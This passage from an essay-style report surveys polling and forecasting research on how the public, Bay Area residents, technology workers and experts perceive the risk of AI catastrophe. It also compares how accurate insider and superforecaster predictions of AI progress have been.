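Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, and Pew asked them for their main reason in their own words. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that the most common answer was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27 percent). A schoolteacher in her forties, for example, feared that children would hand the hard work of learning over to AI. Another 18 percent mentioned false information, 17 percent doubted that people could control AI, and 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. The answers about control were not all about rogue machines, since one man in his sixties thought that society would be too slow to regulate.

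Seventeen percent of 57 percent is about one adult in ten, close to the share of AI researchers who volunteered a similar worry when O'Donovan and colleagues questioned them. The questions differed, but the public and researchers seem to mention control of AI about equally often when they answer in their own words.

Many of the other worries concern everyday life. In March 2026, 64 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Sixty-five percent opposed an AI data center in their own community, and 72 percent of them cited electricity costs. Seventy-six percent said businesses were not open enough about how they used AI. Thirty percent of workers feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent the year before, though a far larger share expected it to reduce jobs in general.

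Many of these answers reflect distrust of the companies. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), which an advocacy group commissioned, found that 59 percent of Californians feared the benefits would go only to the richest households and corporations. Someone who distrusts the companies may hear an AI executive's warning of extinction as another attempt to change the subject.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

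In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. According to *Rating the Risks*, the experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and deaths as the same thing. The laypeople's ratings followed deaths only moderately. They estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of anything on the list in an ordinary year, but almost 40 percent of them expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year.

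Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* explained such ratings with two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when they feel they cannot control it, when it could kill many people at once, and when those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Dread best predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

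An AI catastrophe belongs near the top of both of Slovic's scales. It would kill or disempower everyone, including people who never used AI, and by definition nobody could stop it. It has never happened, its causes would be hidden inside software, and experts disagree about whether it is possible. Slovic's account therefore predicts high concern and strong support for regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

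The account explains less well how the public ranks AI's dangers. Extinction is far more dreadful than a fake video, yet many more Americans are very concerned about deepfakes than about extinction. In TechEquity's survey, 64 percent of Californians were concerned about deepfakes and 34 percent about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. Dread probably matters less when people doubt that the danger is real, and many may doubt that AI could ever seize a weapon, whereas nuclear power stations already existed when Slovic's volunteers rated them.

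The contrast between experts and laypeople does not fit AI neatly either. An AI catastrophe has no yearly death toll, so an expert has to multiply a guessed probability by the number of people who would die. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people within ten years averages 8 million expected deaths a year, nearly seven times the number who die on the world's roads. Some of the most alarmed insiders reason this way, using the experts' method to reach an extreme version of the public's fear. Their result depends almost entirely on the guessed probability.

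### Why a frightening danger can come second

People might rank this danger below others, as they did in the polls on salience, partly because it seems far off. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 60 years, if ever, can reasonably leave it for later, when people will know more about AI. Waiting is unreasonable if the precautions would take decades, or if the insiders' shorter timelines are right.

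Individuals also have little power over the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks she has a 30 percent chance of losing her job to AI within five years, and that a training course would cut this to 20 percent. She also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, but can think of nothing she could do that would noticeably change it. It makes sense for her to spend her evenings on the course, even though the catastrophe would be far worse. This reasoning justifies how she spends her time better than how she votes, because voters acting together could change AI policy, and she can name the issue as a priority without giving anything up.

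A third possible reason is the "finite pool of worry", a phrase the psychologist Elke Weber used in a 2006 article on why global warming did not frighten people more. The hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Applied to AI, it would mean that people worry less about extinction because they are worried about rent and health care.

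Covid tested the hypothesis by giving nearly everyone a large new worry at about the same time. If the hypothesis were right, concern about climate change should have fallen. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) used a long-running German survey and found that people became more worried about health and the economy but no less worried about the climate, and for a while, if anything, more worried about it. British adults surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020 also showed little decline in concern. However, posts about climate change on Twitter became less fearful and angry when Covid cases rose, which fits the hypothesis.

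Weber herself helped run one of the most informative tests, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), which measured attention and worry separately. As Covid spread, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry about them less. The later article, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses*, says there was no conclusive evidence for the original hypothesis.

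The polls on AI fit the idea that people have limited attention better than the idea that they have a limited capacity for worry. People can fear extinction for years while thinking about it only when a pollster asks. But climate change was already familiar when Covid arrived, and a newer fear that people have thought about less might not last as well.

### AI as a normal technology

Putting present harms first makes more sense if society will have time to deal with the later ones. The best-known expert case that it will is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will matter little. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that its largest effects will take decades to arrive, and that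 governments should treat it much as they have treated other powerful technologies.

They argue that AI moves from the laboratory to the wider world in steps, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan illustrates the steps with programming in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop large language models, a company turns one into a code editor, individuals start using the editor to make simple apps, and society adapts last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point to US air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also cite surveys in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

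People who adopted the internet in the 1990s often tried it at work or at a friend's house years before they could afford a computer. One explanation for why AI feels so much faster is that companies now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and everyone has to keep deciding whether to use it. People usually decide not to, but they still feel the pressure.

The case against catastrophe needs a separate argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep powerful AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right aims, and that keeping control does not look especially hard. They acknowledge that a reader could accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety. Labs can use a new model before customers adopt it, so anyone reassured about extinction by their essay is relying on its claims about control, which are the claims that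 alarmed insiders dispute.

They favor policies that build resilience, preparing society to absorb shocks and adapt to them, over drastic attempts to prevent superintelligence. According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, their case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. A voter who wants rules about those harms now could therefore agree with the whole essay.

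### The progress of 2026

By the middle of 2026 AI was writing most new software, but Narayanan said in Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the number of employed software engineers was still growing. He divides their work into roughly equal thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instant and nothing else changed, an engineer could produce at most 50% more. Mounk asked what would stop AI from taking over the other two-thirds within three to ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. We can't tell from 2026 employment figures whether that will happen.

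AI's contribution to its own development is a harder test. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor. They added that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself.

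Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will first study how to measure AI's progress toward self-improvement. They now expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Newer models may do better, and the group plans to repeat the tests.

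Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, doubts that the question matters much, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion. If Smith is right, AI could stay within Naam's limits and still change faster than governments can respond.

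Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that the advanced AI the essay itself envisions would think almost as flexibly as a person, which few people would call normal. People hostile to AI have made the same complaint, including the education writer Audrey Watters in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

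The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with the skeptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their use at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, since it concerns AI's effects on society. That makes the thesis hard to test quickly. Decades of slow change would support it, but people who fear a catastrophe by 2030 cannot wait that long.

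### What the public and the insiders each know

Insiders can object that the public's reasons are only as good as its information. Some of that information is poor. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64 percent of those who opposed a local data center, or about four in ten Americans overall, mentioned water. The writer Andy Masley says in Mounk's interview *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* that these fears usually come from shocking figures presented without comparison, and that AI's water use looks ordinary next to that of other industries. Mounk adds that the same mistake can reassure people, because some conclude that the world will run out of water before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

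Two surveys give little reason to expect that the public would come to agree with the insiders if it knew more about AI. Quinnipiac found that 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In California, however, TechEquity found that people who knew more about AI were less worried about its risks, though keener on regulating it. Both surveys relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and neither result was specifically about extinction.

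Defenders of the public's view object that someone can know how a model works without knowing how a society will absorb it. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a point he conceded. Mounk remembers a now-famous figure in Silicon Valley telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within 18 months.

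Insiders' poor record on social change weakens their forecasts about jobs more than their warnings about losing control of a model. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks the fear of AI self-improvement has become too extreme, but he says in *Iron Makes Iron* that people with that fear have been right about a great deal so far. Insiders' record also doesn't show that society will cope. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI's social effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", and Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with social media.

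Most Americans seem to share that doubt. Fifty-one percent told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 13 percent thought the government was doing enough to regulate it. Americans put present harms first, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, but they are much less confident than the two researchers that their institutions will keep up.

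## Whether living or working near the industry raises alarm

Polls offer little evidence that San Francisco Bay Area residents or technology workers fear an AI catastrophe more than other Americans do. In a 2023 poll, people who used AI often were much more worried about extinction than people who never used it, but the poll could not show that using AI was the cause.

### The San Francisco Bay Area

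*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) compared residents of the nine Bay Area counties with other Californians. YouGov surveyed 1,601 adults in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Bay Area residents used AI more than other Californians and were more enthusiastic about it.

| Answer | Bay Area | California |
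|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least occasionally (employed adults) | 55% | 44% |
| Expect to use AI more at work (employed adults) | 61% | 48% |
| Very interested in AI training at work (employed adults) | 34% | 25% |
| Think AI is very important to US economic growth | 35% | 27% |
| Think technologies like AI will help produce good policy | 40% | 32% |
| Support teaching AI literacy in schools | 56% | 46% |
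| Comfortable with private companies using their personal data | 33% | 25% |

About a fifth of Californians live in the Bay Area. If they also made up a fifth of the sample, these figures come from about 320 people, and fewer for the questions about work. The gaps in the table are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Smaller polls include too few Bay Area residents to be useful here. Of the 500 people in DHM Research's *DHM California Pulse April 2026* (2026), about 87 lived in the Bay Area, including 11 in San Francisco. The firm puts the margin of error for 100 people at almost 10 percentage points.

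Los Angeles was the most pessimistic region about work. Fifty-seven percent of its employed residents expected AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run, compared with about half statewide. Carnegie Endowment's *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (2025), a commentary on the same survey, reports that Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to expect job losses. Still, the most common answer among Bay Area workers was that they would have fewer opportunities.

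*Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2025), a second survey from that autumn, found similar differences among 2,306 adults polled by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). Fifty-seven percent of Bay Area workers used AI at work, compared with 40 percent in the Central Valley. In Los Angeles, 40 percent feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 22 percent in Orange County and San Diego. Neither area is a center of frontier AI development, so distance from the labs is a poor explanation for the 18-point difference. The entertainment business is a more likely explanation, because many people in Los Angeles live close to work that AI might replace, and Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

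Bay Area residents were more worried than other Californians about bias and discrimination, harmful content, lower-quality work, and "hallucinations" (false statements that AI systems present as fact), according to the Carnegie commentary. The commentary gives no percentages for these differences, but it suggests that residents are more aware of the risks because they use AI more. This is plausible for hallucinations, which frequent chatbot users are more likely to notice.

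Politics could explain much of the difference on bias, because the Bay Area is among the most Democratic parts of California. Statewide, 89 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might be biased against disadvantaged people. If a region had 20 points more Democrats and 20 points fewer Republicans than the rest of the state, the share of people concerned would be almost 5 points higher there even if living near AI companies had no effect.

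None of these questions was about extinction. In the closest result Klaus and colleagues report, 56 percent of Californians counted loss of human control over AI among their greatest concerns. Thirty-eight percent said the same of AI helping people build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither publication gives a Bay Area figure for either risk, so the survey cannot show whether residents there fear a catastrophe more than other people do.

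Embold Research conducted a more recent survey, the 2026 Silicon Valley Poll, for a San José think tank and a group of local newspapers. World Journal's *2026年矽谷民調* reports that nearly two-thirds of Bay Area residents thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports almost the same national figure, 64 percent, from the October poll. Forty-seven percent of Bay Area residents expected AI to have a negative effect over the next 20 years, and 18 percent expected a positive one. Annenberg's national survey found similar figures, 42 and 17 percent, although its questions were different.

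Residents of the Bay Area, the leading technology hub, seem about as uneasy about AI as other Americans. Their priorities also seem similar, since the problems they raised most were housing, the cost of living and homelessness. Some of their pessimism about AI may come from a wider pessimism about the region. Eighty-one percent said their own lives were going in the right direction, but only 40 percent said the same of the Bay Area.

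Polls of residents can't show what insiders think, because there are too few insiders. The Bay Area has roughly 6 million adults. Even if 20,000 of them worked at frontier labs or in the circle around them, a random sample of 320 would contain about one. Even if every insider were terrified, the result would barely change. These polls can test whether alarm spreads from insiders to their neighbors, and so far there is little sign that it does.

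### People who have worked in technology

In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they had ever worked in the technology industry. Of those who had, 43 percent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults.

The small difference in concern is not evidence that technology workers are more afraid. Fewer of them were unsure, so they were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51 percent, compared with 45 percent of all adults). Among people who gave an opinion, about 46 percent of technology workers and 48 percent of all adults were concerned.

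Both differences are too small to mean much. YouGov's article does not give the number of respondents who had worked in technology. If they made up a tenth of the sample, or about 218 people, their level of concern could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points lower to 9 points higher than everyone else's. A subsample of that size could reveal a 20-point gap, so the poll makes one that large unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

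The category of people who have worked in technology is also very broad. It includes both someone who answered phones for an internet provider in 2004 and someone who trains models at OpenAI, so the result is poor evidence about the staff of frontier labs. The question was about "a technology", so respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses rather than AI.

Fifty-four percent of technology workers thought it likely that a technology would eventually be more intelligent than people, compared with 46 percent of all adults. About a fifth of each group thought this had already happened. Technology workers seem to have expected more of the technology without fearing it more, which fits the more modest version of the exposure explanation.

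### People who use AI

The clearest link between contact with AI and fear of extinction comes from an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens. In that poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them.

Age accounts for some of this 26-point gap. Young adults tend to use AI more than older people do, and in the same poll they were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about extinction by AI. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other possible causes of extinction. Trying ChatGPT could hardly have made anyone more afraid of dangers unrelated to AI, which suggests that users and non-users already differed before the users tried it. Yet about as many frequent users (70 percent) as non-users (69 percent) were concerned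 about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age either.

Age alone is unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gap between frequent users and non-users. As a rough calculation, suppose that concern depended only on age and was 60 percent among people under 30, 45 percent among those aged 30 to 64, and 30 percent among those 65 and over. Suppose also that 40 percent of frequent users were under 30 and 10 percent were 65 or over, with these shares reversed among non-users. Then 49.5 percent of frequent users and 40.5 percent of non-users would be concerned, a gap of 9 points. Age could produce the full 26 points only if nearly all frequent users were young and nearly all non-users were old.

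Something else must have contributed. Using AI may have, and so may an interest in technology, which could lead the same person both to try a new chatbot and to read an open letter about its dangers. In April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old, and frequent users of AI were still unusual.

The spread of AI since then offers a crude test. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in February 2026. If becoming a user made a person 26 points more likely to be concerned about extinction, this growth should have raised national concern by about 7 points, but YouGov's national figure barely changed between April 2023 and April 2026. Other influences could have lowered concern over the same period, and many of the new users use it only occasionally. About a quarter of adults used chatbots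 daily in 2026, and another quarter less often. Even so, the result makes a large effect from ordinary use seem unlikely.

Newer polls that compare AI users with non-users are about work. In DHM Research's April 2026 survey, reported in *Californians Are Using AI at Work*, 62 percent of workers who used AI on the job said it was good for workers, compared with 27 percent of non-users. Yet 45 percent of the users thought AI could replace their own job, compared with 37 percent of all employed Californians. Even the users saw more harm than benefit for jobs and income inequality. Workers who use AI seem to have a higher opinion of it and to be more likely to think it could do their work, though people who like AI may simply be more willing to use it. Neither opinion is much evidence of how they view the risk of extinction.

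### Why people near other hazards are often calmer

Research on other dangers suggests that people closest to a hazard may be the calmest. Li and colleagues surveyed 2,262 people in damaged and undamaged areas after the May 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, in China's Sichuan province. In *Psychological Typhoon Eye in the 2008 Wenchuan Earthquake* (2009), they reported that people nearer the worst damage were less concerned about safety and health. They named the pattern after the calm center of a typhoon. A follow-up found that the pattern had persisted for about a year.

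Studies of nuclear power have found something similar. Maderthaner and colleagues reported in *Effect of Distance upon Risk Perception* (1978) that people living close to a reactor judged it less risky than people living farther away did. Polls by Bisconti Research have repeatedly found strong support for nuclear plants among Americans living within ten miles of one, though the nuclear industry commissioned those polls, which is a reason to treat their results with caution.

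Living near a hazard does not always calm people. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. More than a year later, Andrew Baum and his colleagues found that nearby residents still showed more signs of stress than people who lived elsewhere. The effect of living near a plant evidently depends on whether it has had an accident.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people near a hazard might be calm. One is that people get used to a danger they have lived with. Bay Area residents, for example, see driverless taxis every day and may stop finding them strange. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so nobody has got used to one. Familiarity with harmless AI could make people feel safe, but it isn't evidence about systems that do not yet exist.

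First-hand knowledge may also affect alarm. People in Sichuan could see which roads were open and whether their neighbors had food, while people in Beijing had only alarming pictures on television. Lab staff similarly know how often a model fails at simple tasks. They may also know about bad behavior that the public has not heard of, so first-hand knowledge could increase their alarm as easily as reduce it.

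Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with one's own actions, fits more directly. A person who can't afford to move away from a reactor can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the reactor is safe. An engineer who has taken a well-paid job at an AI company could likewise decide that AI is safe. Money may also reduce alarm in a simpler way, because people tend to judge an activity less risky when they see more benefit in it, and a nuclear plant provides jobs and tax revenue for the surrounding towns. The AI boom has enriched some Bay Area residents, though it has probably also raised the rent of others.

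People near a hazard may also be calm because frightened people have left or never came. This could affect AI companies more than cities, since turning down a job at a lab is easier than avoiding a whole region. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the average level of alarm among its staff presumably fell slightly, even though no one who stayed had become calmer.

The comparison is limited because an earthquake or a reactor accident does the most damage nearby, while an AI catastrophe would threaten someone in Nebraska as much as someone across the street from OpenAI. Living near a lab brings people closer to its wages, its employees and perhaps its rumors, but not to the danger. If the typhoon eye effect extended to AI, frontier lab staff would be among the least worried people in the country, but some of them have publicly warned about the risk, so this isn't true of everyone.

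### Age, education, income and party

Many people who live near AI companies also work in technology and use AI often. A Gallup survey of more than 22,000 American workers, reported by the Utah broadcaster KSL, found that 12 percent used AI daily in their jobs, with higher use in technology. People in these groups also tend to have more education and higher incomes than average. In a simple comparison between people near the industry and everyone else, an effect of education or income can therefore look like an effect of proximity.

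Education and income, rather than nearby AI companies, could explain much of what looks distinctive about the Bay Area, which has unusually many graduates and high earners. In the survey by Klaus and colleagues, 35 percent of Bay Area residents called AI very important to US economic growth, the same share as among college graduates statewide and people with incomes over $100,000. The share using AI at work was 55 percent in the Bay Area, 51 percent among graduates and 55 percent among high earners. Comparing Bay Area graduates with graduates in Los Angeles would help show whether the place itself matters.

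The effect of age is less clear because it varies by question and has changed over time. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that in May 2026 younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggests that they may be more familiar with AI. But in a Pew survey the following month, McClain and Park found that adults under 30 were as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, and that those 65 and over were less likely to. Familiarity is a weak explanation for the age difference CBS reported because Pew did not find the same difference.

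Party matters more for some fears than for others. In YouGov's early 2026 poll, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. That 9-point gap was much larger than the one between technology workers and all adults, so a sample of technology workers with a larger share of Democrats than the country could look slightly more fearful for that reason alone. But on AI in general, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in mid-September 2026 that views did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. People in Los Angeles, where there are fears for entertainment work, could therefore be more worried about AI in general than people in San Francisco.

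### A survey that could separate the causes

No published survey has put the same question about extinction to Bay Area residents, technology workers, lab staff and similar people elsewhere. Such a survey would need to recruit each group separately, because an ordinary national sample contains almost no lab staff. It would also need a comparison city with similar education and income but few AI companies. Every respondent would answer the same questions about extinction, loss of control, timelines and the issues that mattered most to them. The survey would also record each person's age, education, income, party, use of AI before and after any move or change of job, and number of friends in the industry.

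If about 45 percent of people are concerned about extinction, a survey would need roughly 1,550 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them, or about 390 in each for a 10-point difference. Researchers could recruit that many Bay Area residents fairly easily, but for lab staff they would need the companies' cooperation and a guarantee that no employer would see individual answers.

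Even a large survey would show only who is worried, not why, since people choose where to live and work. Following people who move to the Bay Area for unrelated reasons, such as nurses or the spouses of people with new jobs there, could help researchers learn whether the place itself raises concern. If nurses became more concerned after moving there, while nurses who moved to the comparison city did not, something about the Bay Area would probably be the cause.

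An experiment could more directly test whether using AI raises alarm. Researchers could ask a group of office workers about extinction, then give a randomly chosen half of them an advanced AI agent and help using it for their most difficult work. After six months, they would ask everyone again. If concern rose more among the people with the agent, that would be good evidence that use itself increases alarm. Researchers can't randomly assign people to jobs at Anthropic, so the best available method for lab staff would be anonymous surveys that begin before their first day and continue after they leave.

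## Whose forecasts came closer, and whether discussion narrows the gap

People close to the AI industry have predicted AI's technical progress better than most outsiders, although many of them also underestimated it. Their record is a good reason to take their timelines seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because no forecast of an AI catastrophe has yet been tested. In two studies where worried and skeptical forecasters discussed the danger with each other, hardly anyone changed their mind.

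### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

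One of Todd's examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he forecast that the best AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In another example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

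Todd blames his own misses partly on a mistake about percentages. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent may expect it to rise later from 10 to 12 percent. If the score is doubling, it will rise from 10 to 20 percent.

People trained in AI still made large forecasting errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

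Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he is assessing the judgment of his own circle, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he is open about his errors, and most of the outcomes are easy to check. Eighteen months is also a short period, and AI progress sped up during it, so people who always expect rapid progress will look like good forecasters. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

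The best-known insider forecast is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

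### A tournament about the end of humanity

None of these forecasts was about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about the danger from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT came out.

The organizers could not pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100 because the outcomes would not be known for decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), they instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast. Participants worked in teams, explained their estimates and could revise them during the discussion.

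| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The bottom row compares superforecasters with the AI experts alone. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. A permanent loss of control that left most people alive would count as neither, so these figures exclude some of what many insiders fear from AI.

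Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when their forecasts were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much long-term risk other people saw in AI.

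The format may be part of the reason discussion did not do more to narrow the gap. In a comment on the announcement, one participant said he had never changed his mind in a slow comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Another waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

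About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The disagreement was therefore partly between people inside and outside the community that has worried about AI longest. This community explanation fits the disagreement about as well as the exposure explanation.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. When the institute separately asked members of the public about extinction, it used two versions of the question, one with percentages and one with odds, and gave different examples in each. The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. Answers from people who work with probabilities would probably vary less, but Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody yet knows how to collect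 good forecasts of very unlikely events.

### Scoring the near-term questions

Some of the tournament's 172 questions had deadlines within a few years, and 38 had answers by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored those 38. Four were about AI's abilities. Three of these asked about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the other asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

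| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. How much credit the experts should get depends on whether the four outcomes count as separate surprises or as one. The experts gave each outcome between 2 and 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly. Treated as a single surprise, they favor the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. The same caution applies to the forecasts Todd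 collected, since better models raise mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts made larger errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but experts did so by more. Experts in both fields seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid change rather than a better understanding of AI.

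Most individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the scored questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions is little help in deciding whose p(doom) to adopt.

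Ranking participants by how well they predicted other participants' answers did favor the skeptics, since the best predictors gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. But superforecasters did well on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. It is also doubtful that people who are good at guessing a group's opinions are better at predicting the future.

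### Eight weeks of studying the question together

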